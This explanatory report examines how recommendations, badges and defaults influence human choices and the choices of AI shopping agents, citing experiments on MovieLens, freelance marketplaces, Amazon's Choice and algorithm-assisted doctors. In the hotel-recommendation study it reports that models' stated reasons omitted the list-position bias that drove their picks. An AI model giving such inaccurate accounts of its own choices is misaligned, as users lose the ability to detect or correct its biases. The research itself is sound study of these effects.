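Information may not explain the whole effect of a recommendation. A top pick could stay on the home page for several visits, while a film in the survey appeared only briefly, so repeated reminders may also have helped the recommended films.

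The surveys provide more direct evidence on beliefs. Users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star of expected rating. They were about 3 points less likely to watch a film when their uncertainty about it was at the highest level rather than the lowest.

On average, however, recommendations had no detectable effect on either belief. They did have an effect when users were unsure, as the Bayesian model predicts. For users at the highest level of uncertainty, the estimates imply that a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought their expected rating about 0.05 stars closer to the site's prediction.

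These measured changes are too small to explain the extra viewing. Even if every expected rating moved upwards, the association between beliefs and viewing implies that the chance of watching a film would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth or less of the measured effect. But the surveys probably miss the largest changes in belief, because they recorded expectations only for films that users had not yet watched. Users who were fully convinced by a recommendation may have watched the film before the next survey. Aridor and colleagues therefore regard their test as conservative. The surveys support the information channel, but they don't measure how much of the extra viewing it explains.

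Recommendations also led people to look for more information. Users visited the details page, which has the trailer, synopsis and cast, for 5.7% of the surveyed films that the site recommended and 1.2% of those it did not. Exposure alone made no difference to visits, although this may be partly because users could click on a film on the home page but not in the survey. After visiting a page, users were more certain about the film, and their expectations were about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction. Users chose which pages to visit, so the pages may not have caused these changes. If they did, a recommendation can inform people by making the evidence easier to reach, even if it isn't persuasive in itself.

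Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude in the latest version of *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* that information has a stronger effect than exposure, particularly among less experienced consumers. We would expect this if people rely more on recommendations when they know less.

MovieLens users in the experiment had good reason to treat the site's suggestions as information about quality. The site earns nothing from its suggestions, and the experiment included only people who had already rated more than 100 films, so they knew how good its predictions were. Shoppers may have less reason to trust suggestions from a company that profits when they buy.

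Aridor and colleagues also found that users were more certain about films similar to ones they had seen, which suggests that watching one film teaches people about others like it. But recommending a film had no detectable effect on users' certainty about similar films.

### A badge that helped other sellers

The freelance experiment did find effects on services without an endorsement badge. Many users who were eligible to see badges never saw one, because only 1.2% of the services users came across qualified and the platform put at most one badge on each page of results. About 35% of eligible users did not come across a qualifying service during the 27 days.

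Bairathi and colleagues first compared everyone in the two groups, then only the users who had come across a qualifying service, with or without its badge. The 25.0% and 40.6% increases reported earlier come from the second comparison.

| Effect of the badge | All users | Users who came across a qualifying service |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on endorsed services | +24.3% | +25.0% |
| Clicks on unendorsed services | +1.8% | +2.0% |
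| Orders for endorsed services | +38.3% | +40.6% |
| Orders for unendorsed services | +0.5%, not significant | +2.2% |
| All orders | +1.3%, not significant | +3.1% |

Orders for unendorsed services rose by only 2.2%, but they made up two thirds of the extra orders because unendorsed services were much more common. In the group without badges, every 1,000 users placed about 5 orders for services that qualified for a badge and 241 for services that did not. A 40.6% increase in the first figure is 2 orders, and a 2.2% increase in the second is about 5.

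The gains for endorsed services are similar in both comparisons, but the gain for unendorsed services is much less certain. Looking only at users who came across a qualifying service should reduce noise, because the badge could not have affected anyone else. But it also left the two groups slightly unequal. In the two weeks before the experiment, the users who would later see a badge had viewed 5.6% more listings and clicked on 2.6% more than those in the comparison group. These differences are larger than the estimated effects on total views (4.0%) and total clicks (2.1%).

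To correct for this, Bairathi and colleagues used inverse probability weighting. They estimated each user's probability of being in the badge group from earlier browsing, past orders and other characteristics, then gave more weight to users in the comparison group who resembled those in the badge group. A comparison user with an estimated probability p gets a weight proportional to p/(1 − p), so one with a probability of 0.52 counts about 17% more than one with 0.48. After weighting, the two groups had viewed almost the same number of listings before the experiment.

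Weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers measured. Even after weighting, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in unendorsed orders runs from almost zero to 4.3%, and the gain is not quite significant in a linear regression (p = 0.101). An alternative method, which uses the random assignment as an instrument for seeing a badge, shows no significant increase in total orders. The evidence that the badge helped the rest of the marketplace is therefore modest, although the evidence that it helped endorsed services is very strong.

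The effect on unendorsed services depended on their position and price. Those in the same row as the endorsed service, or in the row directly above or below, lost about 1.6% of their clicks and 4.3% of their orders, while services farther away gained 1.5% in clicks and 4.2% in orders. Services that cost within $5 of the endorsed one had no significant change in orders, while others in the same category gained 3.6%. In a later article, *One Badge, Many Winners*, Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht reassure sellers that a competitor's badge is unlikely to hurt them unless their listing is right next to it.

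Bairathi and colleagues attribute the wider gains to users forming a better opinion of the whole platform. Users may take a badge as a sign that the platform checks its services, or the badge may draw their attention to an excellent freelancer and raise their expectations of the others. Either could persuade them to keep looking. This requires users to be unsure about the platform's overall quality, since otherwise the badge would only change which services they think are good.

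Their main evidence comes from users who saw a service that qualified for a badge in one category, such as translation, and on a later day browsed another category where no service qualified. In the second category, users who had seen a badge in the first viewed 7.4% more listings and placed 6.6% more orders than those who had seen the same kind of service without one. The badge could not have caused this by drawing attention to particular listings, because no listing in the second category had one. The increase in clicks also grew when users saw badges on more days, which counts against the idea that they were merely curious about a new feature.

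But nobody asked these users what they thought of the platform, whereas the MovieLens researchers did ask users about films. Someone who hired a good translator because of the badge might have returned for a logo out of habit or convenience. The comparison also includes only people who later browsed another category, and the badge may have influenced who did so. A better opinion of the platform could plausibly explain the gains, but the experiment does not establish that it does.

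Users who had placed more orders in the previous two weeks responded more strongly to the badge, and the increase in total orders was about 8.5% greater for business users than for personal users. The stronger response among frequent buyers fits the information channel less easily, because they might already know the platform well and learn less from a badge. But they may still know little about a particular freelancer, and people who are already close to buying need less persuasion. The number of past orders reflects both knowledge and readiness to buy, so this result can't separate their effects.

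### Why the gains do not refute F-Regularity

F-Regularity requires that an option without a badge never gains share when another option gets one. It applies to shares of a fixed number of choices, whereas these users could place several orders or none, so the extra orders for unendorsed services don't by themselves violate it. For every 1,000 users, orders for unendorsed services rose from 241 to about 246, and orders for endorsed services rose from 5 to 7. The unendorsed services' share of all orders therefore fell from 98.0% to 97.2%, as F-Regularity would lead us to expect.

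The conflict returns if we treat buying nothing as one of the options. If headphones a, b and c have their usual weights of 5, 3 and 2, and buying nothing has a weight of 90, one visitor in ten buys something. A badge that adds 3 to b's weight raises the total from 100 to 103, and a's share falls from 5% to 4.9%. But if the badge also improves visitors' opinion of the shop and raises the weights of a and c by 10%, a's share rises to 5.3%, because some people who would have bought nothing now buy a. F-Regularity rules out this rise. When most visitors leave without buying, b's badge takes few sales from a, so even a small improvement in the shop's reputation can outweigh the loss.

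Something like this may have happened on the freelance platform, but the published totals are not enough to establish it. Cheung and Masatlioglu's models assume that everyone chooses from the same fixed set, but users who saw the badge viewed about 4% more listings. A service can get more orders because more people see it, even if each of them is no more likely to buy it. The researchers also could not tell whether the extra orders came from people who would otherwise have bought nothing or from people who would have used a competing site.

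The difference between nearby and distant services is also hard to interpret. In the framed Luce model, a badge takes the same proportion of buyers from every unendorsed rival, so the ratio of nearby to distant orders should stay the same, but it fell by about 8%. However, people who scroll further see more distant services and no additional nearby ones, which could lower the ratio without any change in how they compare the services they see.

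A cleaner test would show each visitor one fixed page, randomise the badge and record a single decision, which could be to buy nothing. If giving one service the badge still made an unendorsed service more likely to sell, F-Regularity would be false for that page. Both the framed Luce model and the more general population model would then have to let a badge on one option change the value of others.

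### The Amazon's Choice badge

Amazon's badge is about as rare as the one on the freelance platform. Lill and colleagues audited more than 200,000 search results over 50 days, covering over 90,000 products, and found the badge on about 1.3% of products. Amazon gave it disproportionately to cheaper, better-rated products and to those it sold or delivered itself. On the freelance platform, by contrast, endorsed services cost more, averaging about $52 compared with $39 for the rest. Shoppers therefore can't assume that a badge means good value on every site.

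The audit also followed products as they gained and lost the badge. According to *The Power of the Badge*, when a product gained the badge, its sales performance immediately improved by 11.5 percentage points and it moved up in search results. When a product lost the badge, it kept the better position but the sales boost disappeared. This suggests that position alone did not produce the extra sales.

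However, a badge that goes to popular items can seem to raise sales even if it has no effect. Digiday reported that Amazon's criteria for the badge included being in stock, having a competitive price and having a high conversion rate (the proportion of visitors who buy). A product that became more expensive or less popular could therefore have lost both sales and its badge.

The browser extension experiment avoids this problem because the researchers hid or moved the badge themselves. Its results are in the same direction as those from the freelance platform, but too imprecise to show whether Amazon's badge has a larger or smaller effect.

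They also don't show whether shoppers learned anything from the badge. A shopper who clicks on a product after the extension has moved the badge to it may falsely believe that Amazon selected that product, or may only have noticed the label. Amazon's own choices could mislead shoppers too. Digiday described a BuzzFeed review of dozens of Amazon's Choice products, which found that the company frequently recommended inferior or defective items and products with manipulated reviews. Even shoppers who treat the badge purely as evidence can therefore choose worse because of it if they overestimate how carefully Amazon awards it.

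## Recommendations that people treat as a default

People may follow a recommendation even when they learn nothing from it, because rejecting it would be uncomfortable. Suppose a hospital's software advises a doctor to order a test. She may trust her own judgement more, but if she skips the test and the patient turns out to be ill, she will have to explain why she ignored the software. Someone who doesn't have to explain their decisions to anyone may still expect to regret a mistake more after rejecting advice than after following it.

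In both cases the recommended option works like the preselected headphones in the earlier example, which the shopper kept unless another pair was better by more than a fixed margin. In Salant and Rubinstein's numerical example, the options x, y and z are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the margin is 1.5. If these are pension plans and an adviser recommends x, the client rejects it for z, which is better by 2. If the adviser recommends y, the client accepts it, because z is better by only 1.

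So the client gets the best plan after hearing the worst recommendation, but only the second-best plan after hearing a better one. Whether the better recommendation leaves the client worse off depends on what the margin represents. If it represents real discomfort from rejecting advice, equivalent to a loss of 1.5, then switching from x to z yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 from keeping y.

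### A doctor with an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who gets advice from an algorithm and then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For example, the safe action for a doctor is to order a test rather than send the patient home, and for a judge it is to jail a defendant before trial rather than release them.

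The doctor can make two mistakes. Testing a healthy patient costs c₁, and sending an ill patient home costs c₂. The doctor and the algorithm each know something that the other does not, since she has talked to the patient and it has processed a large database of past cases. She combines its recommendation with her own information to estimate the probability p that the patient is ill. The expected cost is p × c₂ if she sends the patient home and (1 − p) × c₁ if she orders the test, so she should send the patient home when

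p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If both mistakes cost 1, the threshold is 50%.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, Δ, which the doctor expects to bear if she sends a patient home against the algorithm's advice and the patient is ill. After a recommendation to test, her threshold becomes

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

With Δ = 2, the threshold drops to 25%. Suppose the doctor puts a patient's risk at 40% after seeing the advice. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the test. But to the doctor, sending the patient home feels like a loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so she orders the test.

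The model also allows for an extra penalty when a doctor goes against advice and tests a healthy patient, which would raise her threshold for testing after a recommendation to send the patient home. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in many professions. An unnecessary test is unlikely to lead to a malpractice suit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released.

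Loss aversion can produce the same behaviour without a threat of blame. Suppose the doctor compares each result with what would have happened if she had followed the advice, and a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. A mistake made against advice then counts double, which is equivalent to setting Δ = c₂. With both mistakes weighted at 1, her threshold is 33% after a recommendation to test and 67% after a recommendation to send the patient home.

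### Less cautious advice, and silence

A doctor who follows the algorithm too closely wastes what she knows. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the doctor and the algorithm each see a separate score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the patient is ill exactly when the two scores add up to at least 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, we can work out how often the doctor would be wrong under different kinds of advice.

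| Algorithm's advice | Wrong decisions, Δ = 0 | Wrong decisions, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Test if its score is above 0.50, otherwise send home | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Test if its score is above 0.56, otherwise send home | 12.7% | 13.9% |
| Test above 0.71, send home up to 0.36, silent in between | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With a cut-off of 0.50 and no fear of blame, the doctor overrules a recommendation to test when her own score is 0.25 or lower. If she does fear blame (Δ = 2), she overrules it only when her score is 0.125 or lower, so she orders too many tests.

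Since the recommendation to test distorts her decisions, McLaughlin and Spiess propose less conservative advice, with the algorithm recommending the test less often. Raising the cut-off to 0.56 reduces the share of patients recommended for the test from 50% to 44%. They prove that the best cut-off moves in this direction when the extra cost is small, if the problem is reasonably well behaved. In this example the change barely helps, reducing errors from 14.1% to 13.9%.

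Giving no recommendation in the middle cases helps much more, mostly because the doctor learns more from three possible messages than from two. This would reduce errors by about four percentage points even if she had no fear of blame. With Δ = 2, errors fall by five points because she also decides more patients' treatment without a recommendation to worry about.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding an algorithm's probability estimate can improve decisions if people read the estimate as a recommendation, even though withholding it can only remove information. In their second example, the patient's chance of illness is the average of the two scores. The algorithm's prediction then ranges from 25% to 75%, and a doctor who used it perfectly would still be wrong a third of the time. If she instead treated any prediction above 50% as advice to test, again with Δ = 2, she would order the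 test every time she saw such a prediction and would be wrong in 35.4% of cases. Her error rate would fall to about 34% if the algorithm withheld predictions between 40% and 60%. These predictions are the least informative, so she loses little by not seeing them and can rely on her own information instead.

Advice can be worse than no advice when the algorithm knows much less than the doctor but she is too worried about blame to overrule it. But if she cared too little about missed illnesses to begin with, some excess caution after a recommendation to test could improve her decisions. The proposal for silence also assumes that the doctor doesn't feel pressured by the silence itself or by an instruction to decide alone.

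### How strong defaults are and how long they last

Most measurements of default effects concern preselected options. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, reports an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For a yes-or-no choice, this is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who choose an option from 35% to 65%. The effect varied substantially between studies.

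The average may be too high, because studies that find large effects are more likely to be published. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in a meta-analysis of nudges, which are changes in presentation meant to steer people without restricting their options. The corrected average was 0.04, enough to raise an option's share of choices from 50% to about 52%. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies. Its average was also indistinguishable from zero after correction.

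These corrections are a reason to suspect that the estimate for defaults, 0.68, is too high, but they apply to nudges in general, so we can't use them to work out by how much. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that such averages are meaningless with or without a correction, because the studies measure things that can't be compared. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also objects to treating the average as the main finding. If many other nudges do nothing, the average could be near zero even though defaults have large effects.

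Retirement saving provides better evidence on how much of a default effect lasts. Under automatic enrolment, an employer signs workers up for a retirement plan unless they opt out. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) used rule changes in nine US workplace plans as natural experiments and found that automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income in the long run. The previous estimate was 2.2%, according to the InvestmentNews article *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*.

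Some of the plans also raised workers' contributions automatically over time, which added another 0.3% of income. Only 40% of workers with this default accepted the first increase. *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, an article from the Center for Retirement Research, gives separate figures for firms that introduced both policies together. At those firms, the gap in saving between workers hired before and after the change was 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions about workers' behaviour, but 0.8% based on what they actually did.

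Some workers declined the default increases, but others accepted them and still saved less than expected. Many left their employer before they were entitled to keep all of its matching contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. A default can therefore have a lasting effect on a decision but a much smaller effect on the outcome the decision was meant to improve.

Unlike most recommendations, a default also takes effect when people do nothing. Automatically enrolled workers stay in a plan unless they opt out, whereas a doctor has to act to order a recommended test. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found in a laboratory experiment that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. Estimates from automatic enrolment would therefore probably exaggerate the effect of recommending the same plan.

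### Judges, doctors and hiring decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess cite several studies of professionals who received algorithmic advice. The most relevant is Alex Albright's 2023 study of bail decisions, which isolated the effect of the recommendations and found that they changed how judges weighed risks. In the model, this would be a change in the judge's threshold, which is the effect predicted when rejecting advice has a personal downside for the judge.

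Judges do not always follow the algorithm's advice. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. They suggest that judges were following a long-standing norm of treating youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who can appeal to such a norm may also have less to fear when departing from the advice.

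In a study of clinical imaging, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that people followed an algorithm's advice more closely if they saw it at the start than if they first gave a provisional judgement. Fear of blame doesn't easily explain this difference, because a doctor who rejects the advice takes the same risk in either case. People may instead have anchored on the advice, meaning that they started from it and adjusted too little.

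People often fail to get the full benefit of algorithmic advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a 2021 review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people performed best in only 16 of them. People could have followed bad advice or rejected good advice, so this count does not show that they follow recommendations too readily.

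McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an experiment with 1,083 online participants rather than professional recruiters. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, knowing the job each had applied for but not their personality type. The algorithm's input included the personality type but not the job. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Participants could see how the algorithm worked, and had a chance of a $2 bonus for a correct decision.

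| Algorithm's advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Hire everyone except type A | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Hire everyone except types A and E | 81.6% |
| The same, but silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

Hiring everyone except type A was the best rule for an algorithm deciding alone. But participants already knew to hire engineers, so they needed advice about the other applicants, and most type E applicants in that group were bad. Advising against type E raised the share of correct decisions by about five percentage points, even though it made the advice more cautious.

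Withholding part of the weaker advice improved decisions by 2.6 points. Decisions were 1.5 points worse when part of the better advice was withheld, but that difference is small enough to be chance. Participants often, and rightly, overruled the algorithm on engineers. They had no supervisor and faced no penalty for rejecting advice, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who have either. The results suggest that designers should find out where people need help before they consider withholding advice.

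### Separating fear of blame from value and information

Suppose a shop recommends one pair of headphones, and a shopper would lose 2 units of utility by going against the recommendation. Subtracting 2 from the utility of every other pair leads to the same choices as adding 2 to the recommended one. The frame-dependent utility model therefore fits this shopper's choices perfectly, even if the recommendation doesn't make any pair more attractive. Purchases alone can't show whether the recommendation made the headphones more attractive or made it unpleasant to choose something else.

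Testing whether people choose to see a recommendation could help show why they follow it. If a recommendation only makes an option more valuable to shoppers, they have no reason to avoid it, but someone who feels bad about rejecting advice might pay not to receive any. An experiment could also vary whether a supervisor finds out that someone rejected the advice. Fear of blame should matter less when the decision is private, while any effect on people's beliefs or on how much they value the option should remain. People could still feel regret about a private decision, so researchers would also need to vary whether people later learn how the recommended option would have turned out.

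To distinguish the effect of information from fear of blame, researchers could ask the doctor to estimate the patient's risk after she sees the algorithm's advice. Information changes her estimate, while fear of blame changes the risk at which she orders a test. If she tests patients at an estimated 40% risk when the algorithm recommends it, but sends home patients at the same estimated risk when it makes no recommendation, information cannot explain the difference. This method requires honest estimates, and a doctor who has decided to follow the advice may overstate the risk to justify herself.

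McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a version in which rejecting advice carries a fixed penalty whether or not it leads to an error, as in Salant and Rubinstein's rule. If both medical mistakes carry a loss of 1, a fixed penalty of 0.5 gives the same 25% threshold as Δ = 2. The two versions differ when the doctor is certain that a patient is healthy. If the penalty applies only to mistakes, she will send the patient home however large Δ is, but a fixed penalty above 1 will lead her to order a test she knows is useless.

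Ordinary records rarely contain enough to run these tests. A court's files may show that judges jailed more defendants after a recommendation to do so, but not what the judges believed about each defendant. The files also don't show what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so an analyst cannot easily check whether the judges were too cautious. Missing data also makes it hard to tell why business users on the freelance marketplace responded more strongly. Employees may find it easier to justify hiring an endorsed freelancer, but the experiment didn't record whether anyone reviewed their choices.

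## Framing effects when an AI model makes the choice

Some shoppers now have an AI agent compare products for them, so a model, rather than a person, may see the badge or the ranked list. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the US in September 2026 and in the UK in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026), Muse uses its own browser on a remote computer to open shops' pages, compare listings and fill in forms. The user has to approve an order before Muse pays, but Muse has already picked the product by then.

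The sums that AI agents spend are still small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI agents placed $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were 2,000 times as large. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) notes that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

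### Gain and loss wording in a decision model

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, makes decisions without writing any text. It reads a description of a situation and a list of options, gives each option a probability, and returns the option with the highest probability. For *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a series of psychological tests in autumn 2026. One was Tversky and Kahneman's choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, in its original form and in an edited form with the same structure. Each form had a gain wording and a loss wording, and Jev answered each wording 500 times, with the options in reverse order half the time.

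On the original question, Jev chose the certain option every time with the gain wording and 97% of the time with the loss wording. People in the 1981 experiment chose it 72% and 22% of the time, respectively. All 15 of Jev's exceptions occurred when the gamble was listed first. On the edited question, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses.

The wording changed Jev's probabilities far more than its answers. With the gain wording of the original question, Jev gave the gamble a probability of about 5%. The loss wording raised this by 34 percentage points on average, to about 40%. Jev's answer changes only when the gamble's probability passes 50%, so the answer nearly always stayed the same. Similarly, in the frame-dependent utility model, a badge can raise an option's value without making it the favourite.

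On the edited question, the loss wording had the opposite effect, lowering the probability that Jev chose the gamble by about 11 points from roughly 30%. So Jev doesn't simply have a weaker version of the human bias.

These hidden changes matter if software uses the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer service system that acts alone when the leading option has a probability of at least 80% and otherwise asks a person. This system would settle the original question itself when it has the gain wording, but pass it to a person when it has the loss wording.

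Two questions are a narrow basis for conclusions about framing, however many times Jev answers them. Jev could also have done well on the original question because it is famous and Jev had memorised it. In a separate test of probability reasoning, Jev answered a classic question correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this does not prove memorisation. The order of the options also sometimes changed Jev's answers. In one edited task, it chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when that programme came second and 65.6% of the time when it came first.

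### Badges, positions and prices in test shops

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. In each version they shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added "Sponsored" tags, "Overall Pick" tags and warnings that few items were left. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were told to buy something that would suit a typical person, and each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

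For a product with a 10% chance of being selected, an "Overall Pick" tag raised the chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered the chance to 8–9%.

We can convert these effects into prices by dividing each logit coefficient by the coefficient on price. The table shows how much more a seller could charge after each change without affecting the product's chance of being chosen. A negative figure means the seller would have to cut the price.

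| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

A sponsored listing could still be worth paying for if it moved the product to the top row, which all three models favoured. Column preferences varied, with GPT-4.1 favouring the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Strong position effects remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain text list, and telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

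Other researchers have found position effects. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked 12 models to recommend one of five invented hotels, in more than 60,000 calls. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, but one model's preference for first place was about ten times the average. The reasons the models gave for their choices left out the effect of list position, so a user could not have discovered the bias by asking. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports 14,395 trials with three models, in which position explained more of the variation in choices than whether a brand was real or fictional.

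A choice rate may not show how strong a cue is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) matched pairs of headphones and coffee machines on price, rating and specifications, then added a sentence to one product's description. They raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. They ran 113,472 trials, with GPT-4o as the main model.

When prices were equal, GPT-4o nearly always chose headphones described as a bestseller with over 10,000 customers, but it did the same for headphones with an added sentence about a printed serial number. When prices differed, the bestseller claim offset a price increase of 12.9%, while the serial number offset only 2.0%. A recommendation from audio experts offset 19.8% on the headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, for which a recommendation from coffee experts offset 21.6%. GPT-4o was therefore responding to the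 recommendation's content, and not just to the presence of an extra sentence.

GPT-4o also responded to wording that added no information. When one listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the rival's said that 1 out of 10 returns it, the first wording offset a 22.3% higher price. It offset a 1.6% higher price with GPT-4o mini and no price increase with Llama-3.3-70B or Jev. Buecheler and colleagues used only Jev's final answers for this estimate, so the wording may still have changed its probabilities.

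These percentages are much smaller than the ones for "Overall Pick", partly because the tasks differ. When two products are otherwise identical, a small price difference can decide the choice. Allouah and colleagues' products differed in many ways, so the models were less likely to give up a preferred product when its price rose. A price equivalent therefore depends on both the model and the shop in which it was measured.

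### Agents and people facing the same products

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials and recruited 30 people. In the part that allows a direct comparison, agents and people chose between the same 50 pairs of products. Sometimes one product carried a message, for example that it was a best seller or the top pick of the review site Wirecutter.

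On average, a message changed people's chance of choosing the product by 9.9 percentage points. The estimates for the agents ranged from −4.0 to 37.2 points. Ratings had a larger influence on agents. Of the 17 models, 14 were more than 30 points more likely to choose the higher-rated product. The difference for people was 5 points and was not statistically significant.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. This is too strong for the messages, because nine of the 17 models had a smaller estimated effect than the human participants. The largest effects, up to 62 points for GPT-4o, came from pairs with identical ratings and prices. The human participants did not see such pairs, and people might also rely more on a message when little else distinguishes the options. Some messages, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", changed the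 offer itself, so the average effect is not purely a framing effect.

A listing's position may affect AI agents less than it affects people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a listing by less. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

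### Estimating an agent's framing weights

Allouah and colleagues' logit model is close to the framed Luce model, in which a badge adds weight to an option. Their coefficients imply that "Overall Pick" multiplies a product's weight by 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.2 for GPT-4.1 and 6.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If these factors applied to our three pairs of headphones, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, a badge on b would raise its share from 30% to 55% for Claude, 49% for GPT-4.1 and 74% for Gemini.

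This calculation assumes the same factor for every product. A researcher could estimate a separate framing weight for each product by using the same badge-free and single-badge pages as with human shoppers. The researcher should shuffle the products on every call so that position doesn't distort the weights, and could then test whether the weights predict the agent's choices on pages with several badges.

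A researcher can also show the same model every framed set, which is impractical with a person. Someone who has seen a badge on b may remember it after the badge disappears, and would get tired long before the end. A model without stored memory carries nothing over from one call to the next, though an assistant that remembers its user's past sessions would need a reset between calls. Three products need eight framed sets, or 8,000 calls with 1,000 repetitions of each. Ten products need 1,024 sets, or 102,400 calls with 100 repetitions of each, which is fewer than Buecheler and colleagues made.

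The results would still depend on the model's settings. A language model picks words at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model answers with a single word, halving the temperature squares the odds, so a badge that triples an option's odds would then multiply them by nine. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, so the frame-dependent utility model describes it better than the framed Luce model.

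The framing weight also cannot be calculated if an agent always chooses the product with the badge, because the formula then divides by zero. We learn only that the weight is large. Raising the product's price, as Buecheler and colleagues did, lowers the choice rate enough to make differences visible.

A large price equivalent can also come from indifference to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the bestseller at more than double its rival's price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%. A cue can also change how sensitive a model is to price, which a single framing weight would not capture. For GPT-4o, each extra percentage point of price lowered the log-odds of selection by about 1.1 when neither product had a claim, 0.3 with the bestseller claim and 0.1 with the wording about buyers who keep the product.

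The requirement that framing weights are never negative must also be dropped. "Sponsored" tags made all three models in Allouah and colleagues' study less likely to select an item. In Buecheler and colleagues' experiment, when prices were equal, Claude Sonnet chose a product with only a few left in stock 19% of the time, whereas GPT-4o chose it 95% of the time.

Some agents show the user a shortlist instead of picking one product. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) describes this with the Plackett–Luce model, which picks the top item using Luce's formula, removes it, and repeats with the rest. If a badge raises b's weight from 3 to 6, the agent ranks b first and a second with probability 6/13 × 5/7, or 33%. The user chooses from the shortlist, so a badge they never see can still affect what they buy.

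### Shared biases, updates and tuned listings

People's habits differ, and some of them cancel out across a market. But millions of users may rely on the same model, whose habits then affect all their purchases in the same direction. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. The models never chose some brands of stapler.

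Agents can also influence each other. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked 168,480 agents based on 13 models to recommend new songs from their titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. When the songs were in random order, seeing these counts shifted the pattern of recommendations about nine times as far as in an earlier experiment with people. When the most popular songs came first, the shift was about four times as large as in that experiment. The comparison is rough, because the people chose which songs to download and the songs were different.

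An update can change how a model chooses for all its users at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Market shares in the mock shop changed substantially, even though the products and their listings had stayed the same.

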